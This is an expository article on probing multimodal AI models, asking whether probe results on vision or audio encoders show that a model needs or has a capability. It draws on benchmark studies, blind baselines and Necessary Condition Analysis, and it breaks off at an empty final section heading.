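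LLaVA-1.5 got only 25.3% of the MMVP pairs right, and some of its failures arise after the encoder. One decoding method compares the model's next-word predictions with and without the picture, and boosts the words that the picture makes more likely. It raised the score to 31.3% without changing the model's weights. Li and colleagues also tried a more lenient scoring rule, under which a pair is correct if the model favours the first answer more strongly for the first picture than for the second. Under this rule, where chance is 50%, LLaVA-1.5 scored 73.3% and CLIP scored 64.0%, even though Tong and colleagues had chosen the pairs because CLIP embeds them almost identically.

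The encoder could still be responsible for some of the failures, because the patch tokens could lack the relevant detail in some of the pairs that LLaVA-1.5 didn't distinguish. With guessing at 50%, its score of 73.3% implies that it distinguished about 47% of the pairs.

### Comparing regions with phrases

CLIP's pooled vectors are a bottleneck only because CLIP's scoring rule uses nothing else. Miranda and colleagues changed the rule and left the encoders alone. Their method has four steps:

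1. Cut the picture into overlapping crops of various sizes.
2. Split the caption into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keep the full caption as well.
3. Embed every crop and every phrase separately, and find the crop with the highest cosine similarity to each phrase.
4. Average those similarities to get the score for the whole picture and caption.

They tested it on synthetic scenes in which the two captions have the same words but swap, for example, the colours of two objects. These are some of the group scores, in percent:

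| | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| CLIP, matching regions | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| SigLIP 2-G | 6.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| SigLIP 2-G, matching regions | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |

The colour and material scores of SigLIP 2-G, a larger and newer dual encoder, show that it can support these distinctions. For size and quantity, neither model scores much above the 16.7% expected from independent random scores. This is probably because a crop around one object hides its size relative to the others, and counting requires the whole scene.

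This method runs the encoder again on every crop, so each object can get its own vector. It therefore doesn't show that the original pooled embedding contained each object's colour. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), reports that processing the crops is essential to the gains.

In a second experiment, Miranda and colleagues ran the encoder only once per picture. They trained one small transformer to score image-caption pairs from CLIP's patch and word vectors, and another to score them from its pooled embeddings. They trained both on ordinary captioned photographs and kept the encoders frozen. On the synthetic scenes, the average group score was 15.1% with patch and word vectors and 1.2% with pooled embeddings. Fine-tuning all of CLIP on the same photographs left its score at 1.4%.

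Miranda and colleagues take this as evidence that comparing pooled embeddings is the main bottleneck, which seems right for matching as CLIP does it. But linear probes and maps trained on synthetic scenes can read colours from the pooled embeddings, so the 1.2% doesn't show that they lack the information. The result is better evidence that a model can learn a general matching rule more easily from separate patch and word vectors. Even that rule did not transfer very well, since 15.1% is slightly below what independent random scores would give.

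Negation is a similar case. *Similarity Is Not Logic* reports that a search for "umbrella and no person" returns pictures with both, even when the model reliably detects umbrellas and people. The text embeddings contain some trace of the "no", but it doesn't affect the ranking because it is too weak or points in the wrong direction. According to the paper, the failure comes mainly from the way similarity adds up the evidence for each concept.

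### Language models that compensate for weak visual features

Later computation can also bypass what was probed. If a probe finds no sign of "ear" in the patch tokens that cover a cat's ear, the language model might still identify the ear from the tokens for the rest of the cat.

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested this on several LLaVA-style models, using 567 pictures with labelled parts of animals and people. They took the language model's internal vector for each patch and applied the model's output layer to it, to see which words the vector favoured. This technique is called the *logit lens*. If the right word for the part came in place r among V words, the score was

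1 − log r / log V,

and each part got the score of its best patch. First place gives a score of 1. With a vocabulary of 32,000, eighth place gives 0.8, which is about the average that the main models reached or exceeded.

Takishita and colleagues then stopped the patches of a part from taking in information from the rest of the picture. When they did this only in the language model, scores fell slightly, so the vision encoder had already supplied most of what was needed. When they did it in both, scores fell sharply. When they did it only in the vision encoder, scores largely recovered as the vectors passed through the language model, although the first result might have suggested that this would lower scores almost as much as blocking both.

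For these models, then, combining a part with its surroundings is necessary for identifying the part well, but the vision encoder doesn't have to do the combining. A probe on the encoder's output could therefore fail while the full model succeeds. This doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because the language model also receives the tokens for the surroundings, so the information it uses is already somewhere in its input.

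The compensation has limits. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, blocking the last six of the vision encoder's 24 layers made almost no difference, but blocking the last 12 and then the last 18 lowered scores towards the level for blocking all 24. The language model apparently can't replace the basic visual processing of the early layers. A smaller model, BakLLaVA 7B, did not fully recover even when only the last six layers were blocked.

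The weakness in these experiments was artificial, and the logit lens reads internal vectors, not answers to questions. The experiments show that a language model can compensate for a weak encoder, but not how often it does so for the weaknesses CLIP actually has.

### Tasks that don't need the information

A benchmark may test something easier than the capability it is named after. ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), for example, shows a model a picture with two captions, one correct and one with words swapped. The wrong caption is often absurd, so anyone can choose "horse eating grass" over "grass eating horse" without looking at the picture.

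Kamath and colleagues showed ChatGPT two examples, then gave it the captions without the pictures. It was right on 90% of the items about relations and 80% of those about attributes, compared with 81% and 71% for negCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to be more sensitive to word order. On the two tests based on shuffled word order, ChatGPT scored 86% on both, while negCLIP scored 91% on one and 86% on the other.

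ChatGPT never received the pictures, so its score on ARO is a false positive if the target capability is matching captions to pictures. If the capability is defined as a high score on ARO, a model needs no information about the picture to have it, and a probe that detects a defect in the image encoder can't rule it out.

In the accuracy bound r + (1 − r)g, the guessing rate g can be 0.9, as ChatGPT's result shows, rather than the 0.5 expected from picking between two captions at random. If a probe recovers nothing from any of the pictures (r = 0), the bound then implies only that the model will score no higher than 90%. negCLIP's 81% is below that, so it is not evidence that negCLIP used the pictures, although it may have.

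ControlledImCaps closes this loophole by pairing its pictures. A model that ignores the pictures makes the same choice for both, so its text score is zero. But a model can still use shortcuts within the pictures. To match "a dog before catching a frisbee" and "a dog after catching a frisbee", it could associate "after catching" with a frisbee in a dog's mouth. It would pass without any general grasp of "before" and "after", so a model could fail a probe for that grasp and still score highly.

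### Taking away the sound or the picture

A *blind baseline* measures how well a model does on a benchmark when researchers withhold the input that the questions are about. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) collected 658 short videos in which the source of the sound is visible, such as a ringing church bell, and asked models to choose the label that best described the sound. When they replaced the soundtrack with silence, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite still chose the right label 59.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 46.6%.

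The models must have inferred the sounds from the frames, and the choice of videos made this easy. A model could therefore score 59% on this test even if a probe showed that its audio encoder was useless.

Withholding the sound shows what the test requires, but not what a model does when it has both inputs. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced each soundtrack with one from a different kind of event, for example putting a dog's bark over the picture of the church bell. Gemini's accuracy on the sound questions fell to between 1% and 4%, so it was relying almost entirely on the picture. Qwen's accuracy fell much less, which suggests it did use the sound, although the picture misled it. The two models had looked fairly similar when the sound was missing.

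Benchmarks for images have the same problem, even with much stronger models. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that frontier models will answer questions about a missing picture as if they could see it, describing the picture and reasoning from the description. It defines a *mirage score* as a model's accuracy without the images, b, divided by its accuracy with them, a. For every model and benchmark tested, b was larger than the improvement from adding the images:

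b > a − b, and therefore b/a > 1/2.

So each model could get more than half of its usual score without any pictures. Some of this may come from guessing rather than shortcuts, because the mirage score doesn't subtract guessing. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random without the pictures gets 25%. If it gets 45% with the pictures, its mirage score is 0.56, even though it has learned nothing from the wording. Subtracting the guessing rate g from both accuracies gives (b − g)/(a − g), which is zero in this example.

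Benchmarks without this weakness are possible. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, a model that was not shown the pictures got 67 of 522 tasks right at least once in three attempts, but only 4 of them all three times. If the model had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, it should have gotten about one in seven of these 67 tasks, or nearly 10, right every time. Its successes without the pictures therefore look like luck. One exception is a question about what caused a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, where the wording suggests a flood.

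Other designers included such checks from the start. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, tests models once without the image and once without the question. In the second test, models still see the image and any answer options, so a high score would mean that they can pick the right option without knowing the question.

A low blind score shows only that a model needs something from the picture. Testing whether it needs the particular information that a probe tested for requires a more selective change to the picture. To test for left and right, researchers could mirror each photograph. This swaps the two sides but leaves the objects and their colours the same, so a model that relies on which side an object is on should change its answer.

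## Why passing a probe does not establish the capability

A model that passes a necessary probe can still fail because it lacks something else the capability requires. For example, a decoder could usually recover "left" or "right" from RoBERTa-CLIP's text embeddings, but the model almost never matched both captions of a left/right pair correctly.

### What else has to work

A dual encoder can fail to match images with captions if their embeddings are not aligned, even when both contain the relevant information. Suppose the image embedding is (1, 0) when an object is on the left and (−1, 0) when it is on the right, while the caption embedding is (0, 1) for "left" and (0, −1) for "right". A linear probe can read the side from either embedding without error. But all four dot products between image and caption embeddings are 0, so the model can match them only at chance. CLIP seems to have a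 milder form of this problem with the colours of objects.

A generative model has to do more with the information. To answer "What colour is the traffic light?" about a picture with a red light, it needs four steps to work:

1. The vision encoder and the connector pass on the colour in the patch tokens.
2. The language model locates the few tokens that cover the light among hundreds of others.
3. It reads the colour out of them, which means turning a pattern of numbers into the word "red".
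4. It lets this decide the answer, even if it has a tendency to answer "green".

A probe on the patch tokens tests only the first of the four steps. Even if the probe never fails, the model completes the other three on only 73% (0.9³) of the pictures if each succeeds independently 90% of the time. If any of the three always fails, the model can answer correctly only by chance.

Researchers have found signs of problems at each of these later steps. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) raised the accuracy of models from four families, without any training, by highlighting the image regions that contained the evidence. This suggests that the models had the evidence but did not use those regions enough.

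Models seem to have more trouble using the information in their internal features when there is no word for what they have to recognise. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models do much better with things that have names than with things that don't, although probes find enough information in the features in both cases. Teaching the models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap.

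The last step can fail when a model strongly expects a particular answer. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on altered versions of classic visual illusions, and many gave the same answer after the picture had changed. Some models also prefer one answer whatever the picture. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026), models had to judge which of two objects was nearer. None did significantly better than chance, and most tended to answer "near".

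### Overlapping circles and crossing lines

An early experiment shows how large the gap between a probe's results and a model's answers can be. In 2024, four leading models, including GPT-4o, averaged only 58% on BlindTest, a set of seven visual tasks that are trivial for people, such as counting how often two lines cross. To find out whether the vision encoders were to blame, *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton et al., 2024) trained linear probes on two small open models. Each probe was a classifier trained on the average of a picture's patch vectors, taken either before or after the connector.

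| Accuracy (%) | Probe before connector | Probe after connector | Model's answers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line crossings, Phi-3.5 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 33.1 | 33.3 |
| Line crossings, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 100 | 100 | 37.8 | 33.3 |
| Two circles, Phi-3.5 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 73.2 | 50 |
| Two circles, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 100 | 100 | 83.6 | 50 |

On the line plots, the probe on Phi-3.5 was almost perfect, but the model itself did no better than guessing. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the language models had access to the information they needed but failed to turn it into correct answers.

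The probes had an advantage in this comparison because each was trained on thousands of labelled pictures of its own task (8,880 for the circles and 4,410 for the lines), while the models had to answer a written question without that training. The result shows that the patch vectors distinguish the pictures, but a model with the same training might also have done well.

### Dog breeds, counting and positions

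Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, placed probes at three points in several models: after the vision encoder, after the connector, and on the language model's output vectors. They compared these probes with the model's written answers. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, in percent:

| Task | Encoder | Connector | Language model's output | Written answer | Chance |
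|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 6.6 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 6.6 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 25 |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 25 |

The loss on dog breeds happens almost entirely inside the language model. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the fine-tuning data is responsible, because only 0.17% of it concerns dog breeds. In LLaVA-NeXT, a later model, accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31.0% to 49.4% as the language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters. The probe on the encoder stayed at about 90–91%, so it did not reflect this difference in capability.

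A model can also fail very late, between its output vectors and its written answer. For bird species, a probe on InstructBLIP's output vectors was right 60.7% of the time, but the model's written answers were right only 13.0% of the time.

The pattern reverses in the last row of the table, where the model does better than the probe on its own encoder. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the low probe score to the encoder losing spatial information. But the language model receives the image only through the encoder, and a similar language model without any image scored 25.6%, close to chance. By the data processing inequality, the patch tokens must contain more spatial information than the probe extracted. The probe probably scored low because it averages the patch vectors first, which discards much of the information about where things are. So for positions, a high score on this probe is not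 necessary for the capability either.

### Reading the vision encoder directly

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made a similar comparison mostly without training any probes. They took models that combine a frozen vision encoder with a connector and the language model Vicuna, and chose six tasks that require looking at pictures but no expert knowledge. For each task, they compared the full model's answers with a direct readout of the same encoder:

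- In three matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and another has four. The right match can be the same part of a similar object (semantic correspondence), the same spot in a scene under different light or from another angle (low-level matching), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). The readout picks the point whose patch vector has the highest cosine similarity to the reference.
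- In the 3D task, all but one of three or four pictures show the same object from different angles. The readout picks the picture whose summary vector is least similar to the others.
- For art style, the readout compares Gram matrices, which record which visual features tend to occur together but not where, and picks the painting closest to the reference.
- For depth, a trained decoder predicts how far away each part of the scene is, and the readout compares the average depth in two boxes.

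Here are the results in percent for two of the four encoders they tested:

| Task | Chance | DINOv2, direct | DINOv2, full model | CLIP, direct | CLIP, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| 3D object awareness | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 |
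| Art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
| Depth | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 |

The full model scored close to or below chance on every task except depth. On depth, the models still scored about 60% with a blank image, so most of the full model's advantage over chance doesn't come from the picture. Replacing the picture with a blank image changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points on every task for all four encoders.

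Fu and colleagues describe the encoders as well above chance on all tasks, but SigLIP did not pass the direct readout for object affordance, scoring 24.8% where chance is 25%. The full model's weak performance on that task is therefore not an example of unused information.

The comparison also shows that ranking encoders by the performance of the models built on them can be misleading. DINOv2 had the best direct score on five of the six tasks, yet the model built on it was not the best on any.

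Fu and colleagues then tested three explanations for the gap, one of which was that visual information degrades as it passes through the model. They applied their readouts to the visual tokens at successive layers of the connector and the language model, and the scores mostly held up, apart from some drops in the last layer. As they point out, a successful readout is sufficient to show that the information is still there, but not necessary, because the language model might use the information in a different way.

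They also considered whether the models had misunderstood the questions. To find a better prompt, they added one, five or ten trainable vectors in front of the question and optimised them on 1,000 examples of each task. Accuracy improved only slightly.

That left the language model's use of the visual information. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, tuning the language model helped most on the majority of tasks and also reduced the models' preference for certain answer letters. Fu and colleagues measured this preference by the smallest share of answers that would have to change for each letter to appear as often as it does in the answer key. For low-level matching, this share was 49% in the original model, 50% after tuning the encoder, 36% after tuning the connector and 12% after tuning the language model.

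These results make the language model the most likely weak point. But fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal one, so the improvement doesn't prove that the language model could already make these comparisons.

The direct readouts also solve an easier problem than the full model. In the matching tasks, the readout is given the coordinates of the marked points, while the full model has to find the points and their letters in the picture. Part of the gap may therefore come from the full model failing to locate the points. Fu and colleagues' analysis supports this, since the original model's attention did not consistently pick out the points in any layer, and tuning the language model improved its attention to them.

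The full models also received the pictures stitched together into one image. The stitching can't explain the whole gap, because three other models that accept separate images scored only 32–43% on the 3D task. The best of them reached 45% with one worked example.

### Estimating how many errors are failures of use

A model can answer a question wrongly because the evidence is missing from its internal representations, or because the evidence is *encoded but unused*. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate how often each happens. Let φ = 1 if a model's representations of a picture contain enough evidence for the right answer, and φ = 0 if they don't. The quantity they want is

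μ = P(φ = 1 | the model answers wrongly),

the share of errors that are failures of use. Nobody can observe φ directly, so they estimate it with a probe called VELens.

They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, giving a list of possible answers each time. Suppose the right answer is "red". VELens looks for evidence of it in three steps:

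1. At each layer of the language model, it applies the logit lens to the patches that cover the object. This ranks all the words in the vocabulary for each patch.
2. For each patch, it computes the share of the competing colour words that rank below "red". Averaging over the patches gives one score per layer.
3. A logistic regression combines the layer scores into a verdict on whether the evidence is there. Its training examples are attributes that human annotators marked as present or absent.

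A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself, and an error counts as a failure of use only if both probes detect their targets. In these models the patches come before the question and each token can use only earlier tokens, so the patch vectors can't contain information from the question.

Veikherman and colleagues measure how well the probes separate present attributes from absent ones using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen present attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Their best combination of probes, which uses the model's attention to find the object, reached 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

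The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. If the probes were perfect, these would be the values of μ.

### Bounds for an imperfect probe

To allow for mistakes by the probe, Veikherman and colleagues derive a lower and an upper bound on μ. Let q be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and b the probability that it finds none when there really is none. The errors that lack evidence make up a share 1 − μ of the total, and the probe flags a share b of those. It may also flag some that do have evidence, so

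q ≥ b(1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − q/b.

Because b is unknown, Veikherman and colleagues replace it with a rate they can measure. They add noise to the object in each picture the model got wrong and record the share, n, in which the probe then finds no evidence. The lower bound is 1 − q/n.

The upper bound is (1 − q)/d, where d is the share of cases in which the probe finds evidence after everything around the object is blurred to make it stand out.

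Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the probe finds evidence in 84 of them and no evidence in 16. After the noise, it finds no evidence in 70 of the 100 pictures. If it also flags at least 70% of the original errors that lack evidence, there can be at most 16/0.7, or about 23, such errors, so at least 77 are failures of use. After the blurring, the probe finds evidence in 89 pictures. If it also detects at least 89% of the original errors that have evidence, there can be at most 84/0.89, or about 94, such errors. Under these two assumptions, between 77% and 94% of the errors are failures of use.

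The actual lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These bounds imply that the probe found no evidence in about 69% of LLaVA's noisy pictures and 77% of Qwen's. The upper bound is less useful. For LLaVA it is about 95%, because blurring the surroundings hardly changed the detection rate.

Both bounds depend on an assumption that Veikherman and colleagues call *probe dominance*. It states that the probe is at least as good at recognising real cases as altered ones:

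- P(finds none | error, evidence absent) ≥ P(finds none after noise | error);
- P(finds evidence | error, evidence present) ≥ P(finds evidence after blurring | error).

Their reason is that altering a picture is an imperfect way to change the evidence in it. Some noisy pictures still contain enough evidence for the right answer, and the probe should detect that evidence. The noise experiment may therefore understate how well the probe recognises missing evidence.

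But the lower bound could also be too high, because the probe may fail to find evidence more often in the noisy pictures than in real cases of missing evidence. Suppose a photograph of a banana is so dark that the encoder doesn't record its colour. The patches may still encode that it is a banana, which could be enough to push "yellow" up the ranking, and the probe would then find evidence that isn't there. Noise can remove this cue along with the colour, because it can make the banana harder to recognise.

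The bound is quite sensitive to this. For LLaVA, with q = 15.6%, it would change as follows:

| Share of errors without evidence that the probe flags (b) | Lower bound on failures of use |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83% |
| 69% (the rate implied for noisy pictures) | 77% |
| 40% | 61% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 15.6% | 0% |

In the last row, the probe's results are compatible with every error being a failure to encode the evidence. This is very unlikely for a probe that separates present from absent attributes so well overall. But b concerns only the pictures the model got wrong, which may be harder for the probe too.

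Stronger noise also raises the lower bound, because it makes the probe fail more often. With 90% noise, the probe found evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's errors, and the bound would be about 83%. Veikherman and colleagues chose 30% because the object is still recognisable at that level and the right answer stays the same.

Researchers could check the assumption more directly for colour by turning only the object grey and leaving its texture and surroundings unchanged. If the probe still indicated the original colour, the result would have to come from other cues.

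The labels are another possible source of error. To simplify the answers, Veikherman and colleagues merged similar descriptions, so that "beige" became "white" and "octagonal" became "triangular". A model that calls a beige sofa brown is therefore marked wrong. The probe can learn from its training labels that beige counts as white, but the model is not given this rule, so some apparent failures to use information may be differences in wording.

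Veikherman and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by increasing the language model's attention to the object. At every layer, they multiplied the weight on the object's patches by about 7.4, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong.

We would expect this difference if the probe can at least partly distinguish the two kinds of error. But the errors with detected evidence may also come from clearer pictures, where errors would be easier to correct anyway. Veikherman and colleagues don't report a comparison in which they boost attention to another part of the picture, which would show whether the corrections depend on the object's patches. About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence also remained uncorrected, so if the probe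 is right about them, locating the object was not the only problem.

The method suits questions about one property of one object. As Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge, detecting a cat and a dog separately doesn't show that a model has encoded which is on the left.

### Does the probe supply the ability itself?

A trained probe may pass even if the model has not encoded what the researchers were looking for. The probe could learn the task from its training examples and perform computation that the model never does, or it could rely on a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer.

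One common safeguard is a control task with shuffled labels. Chandhok and colleagues used one, and *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) shuffled the labels 1,000 times per probe to find the score that a probe would exceed only 5% of the time if the features and answers were unrelated. A score well above this level shows that the probe has found something related to the right answer, but that could be a misleading cue. Shuffling breaks the link between such a cue and the labels too, so a probe that relies on the cue also passes this check.

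Researchers can also test whether the probe can do the task without the encoder. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) studied whether models can judge the slant of a surface from its texture. Linear probes found this kind of geometric information in the vision encoders of four models, but almost none in the raw patches that enter the first layer. A probe on the raw patches judged curvature correctly 56.5% of the time, close to chance. The encoder's layers must therefore have made most of this information readable to the probe.

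Testing a probe on unfamiliar cases helps show what it has learned. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a probe only on circles that barely overlapped or barely missed each other, it also classified circles with larger overlaps and gaps perfectly. A probe trained only on the larger distances did badly on the small ones, presumably because it had learned a cruder cue that was good enough for the easy pictures. The results on their line plots are less conclusive because every line bends at the same horizontal position, so a probe could do well on these plots without being able to recognise crossings in general.

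Fu and colleagues avoid most of this problem because five of their six readouts have no trained parameters and so can't have learned the task. But the researchers still supplied part of the ability by deciding to match points by comparing their patch vectors, and to measure style by which features occur together. The full model has to work out from the question what to compare.

These doubts matter most for the claim that a model encodes information it doesn't use. They don't make passing a probe stronger evidence of the capability, because if the probe computed part of the answer, the model has shown even less ability of its own.

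A pass may be better evidence of what a model could learn with a little training than of what it can already do. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, models that had failed to judge slant did reasonably well after fine-tuning on the task, as one would expect if their encoders already contained the geometry. But a probe doesn't show how much training the rest of the model would need.

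## Text-only benchmarks as predictors: correlation compared with necessity

Developers usually build an audio-language model by connecting an audio encoder to an existing language model, called the backbone. They want to know which backbone will work best before they train the combined model. One proxy that takes little compute is a written test about sound. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, gave language models such tests, then trained eight of them with the same audio encoder and recipe. The correlations between text-only and audio scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

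Text-only tests have been recommended for choosing a backbone because they take little compute. The correlation between text scores and audio performance doesn't establish that a high text score is necessary, so a low score doesn't show that a language model can't become a good audio model.

### The empty corner

Here are two invented groups of 100 models each, with the correlation between proxy and target in the last column:

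| | Low proxy, low target | Low proxy, high target | High proxy, low target | High proxy, high target | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.80 |
| Group B | 10 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 0.11 |

In group A the correlation is strong, but a high proxy score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high target score, because five models score high only on the proxy and five only on the target. In group B every model with a high target score also has a high proxy score, which is consistent with necessity, but the correlation is weak because most models with a high proxy score do badly on the target.

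On a scatter plot with the proxy on the horizontal axis and the target on the vertical axis, the upper-left corner, where the proxy is low and the target high, should be empty if a high proxy score is necessary for a high target score. The lower-right corner should be empty if a high proxy score is sufficient. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a sloping line, and a few points in either corner hardly change it if there are many others.

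An empty corner can also occur by chance. In group B, only 10 models have a low proxy score and only 10 have a high target score. If the two scores were unrelated, there would be a 33% chance that no model had both.

### Necessary Condition Analysis

The management researcher Jan Dul developed a method for studying empty corners in scatter plots. In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, Dul (2016) found that papers in his field often called something "necessary but not sufficient" and then tested the claim with a correlation or a regression.

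One of his examples concerns 342 applicants to a graduate programme in sociology at Berkeley. Of the 243 who scored at least 620 on the quantitative part of the entrance exam, 34 got in. Of the 99 who scored lower, one did. A faculty member had vouched for that applicant's quantitative ability, and the committee trusted this more than the exam. A good score was therefore almost necessary, but other evidence of quantitative ability could replace it.

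For graded scores, the method draws a *ceiling line* along the top left of the data. The simplest version is a staircase. It starts at the case with the lowest proxy score, runs to the right until it meets a case with a higher target score, steps up to that case, and continues in this way. No case lies above it. The *effect size* is

d = C / S,

where C is the empty area above the staircase and S is the area of the rectangle that spans the lowest and highest scores on both axes. Dul suggests calling an effect below 0.1 small, from 0.1 to 0.3 medium, from 0.3 to 0.5 large and anything above that very large. He also uses 0.1 as a rough threshold for accepting a claim of necessity. Another version fits a straight line through the corners of the staircase, which usually leaves a few cases above the line.

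The result can differ sharply from that of a regression. Among 108 sales representatives, ambition explained only 7% of the variation in sales ability, but the straight ceiling line implied that the least ambitious could not reach the highest ratings. For another personality trait, the regression line sloped slightly downwards, yet fairly few representatives with low trait scores had high sales ratings.

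To check whether an effect size could be due to chance, Dul, van der Laan and Kuik (2018), in *A Statistical Significance Test for Necessary Condition Analysis*, proposed a permutation test. It shuffles the outcomes among the cases thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data have an effect size at least as large as the real one. In a study of 48 business partnerships, the effect size of trust on innovation was 0.31, and only 17 of 10,000 shuffles reached it. The test matters because, in their simulations with unrelated variables, small and skewed samples sometimes had effect sizes above 0.6.

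A small p-value is evidence that the two variables are related, but it doesn't show that one is necessary for the other. Two scores that merely tend to rise together also leave the upper-left corner emptier than shuffling would. Necessity can also produce a correlation, as a simulation in *NCA's statistics* shows. Dul and colleagues therefore also require a theoretical reason to expect necessity. Without one, the method can mislead as badly as a correlation. Dul gives the example of the number of nesting storks and human births in a German region, where the effect size is 0.73.

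The ceiling also depends on very few cases, so one outlier can change it drastically. Becker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Must-have, or maybe not?*, distinguish a strict reading of necessity, under which a single counterexample refutes the claim, from a looser one, under which the outcome *typically* doesn't occur without the condition. For the looser reading, they redraw the ceiling without the most extreme observations, up to 5% of the sample, and compare the growth in effect size with what evenly spread data would give. This is helpful with thousands of survey responses, but in a sample of eight models, each model is 12.5% of the data, so the 5% limit doesn't allow even one to be excluded.

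### A written test about sound

Lu and colleagues' written test, AKB-2000, has 2,000 multiple-choice questions in six categories, from music and everyday sounds to phonetics and audio technology. Three proprietary models drafted the questions, and the test includes only those that two reviewers with a background in audio both approved. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The 12 open-weight models in the study scored between 45.90% (Llama-2-7B) and 86.35% (Phi-4-14B).

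A second text-only test uses two existing audio benchmarks, MMAU and MMAR, which consist of questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro converted each recording into a detailed text description, and the language models answered the questions from the description alone.

For the audio test, Lu and colleagues connected eight of the models to the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Each language model first wrote answers to prompts about 500,000 text descriptions of recordings. The training then adjusted a connector so that the model would give the same answers when it received the recording instead. The encoder and the language model stayed frozen. These are the results in percent, in order of the AKB-2000 score:

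| Backbone | AKB-2000 | MMAU from descriptions | MMAU with audio | MMAR with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.10 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 47.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 69.05 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-4B | 70.00 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.95 | 66.8 | 61.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.70 | 64.5 | 66.6 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.00 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.05 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 52.9 |
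| Phi-4-14B | 86.35 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 52.5 |

The correlation between AKB-2000 and MMAU with audio is 0.75. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.95. Even that interval is calculated as if the models were independent, although four are from the Qwen family.

A model can score higher with audio than with descriptions of it, even when the descriptions are very good, as Gemini's are. On MMAU, three of the eight models did better with audio, one of them, Phi-4-mini-4B, by almost five points. On MMAR, all eight did worse with audio.

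### An apparent ceiling

The three backbones at or below 70% on AKB-2000 reach at most 61.0% on MMAU with audio, while the five above 78% reach between 61.1% and 66.6%. This looks like the empty corner that necessity predicts. The staircase leaves four empty strips, and adding up their areas (width times height) gives

C = 0.95 × 10.2 + 0.95 × 9.7 + 8.95 × 5.6 + 1.75 × 4.9 = 77.6.

The whole rectangle's area is 18.25 × 10.2, or about 186, so the effect size is 0.42, which is large by Dul's benchmarks. There are 40,320 ways to assign the eight audio scores to the eight text scores, and 934 of them leave at least as much empty space, so the p-value is about 0.02.

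But nearly two thirds of the empty area lies between text scores of 70.00% and 78.95%, where there are no models. Llama-3-8B, which scored 73.45% on AKB-2000, would have fallen in this gap, but it was not one of the eight models that Lu and colleagues trained with audio. *Data analysis*, a guide to the method, treats having many cases with both a low condition and a low outcome as support for necessity, and here there are only three.

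The evidence that a high text score is sufficient for a high audio score is weaker than the evidence that it is necessary. Phi-4-14B has the highest text score of the eight models, but its MMAU score with audio is only 0.1 points above that of Phi-4-mini-4B.

### The counterexample

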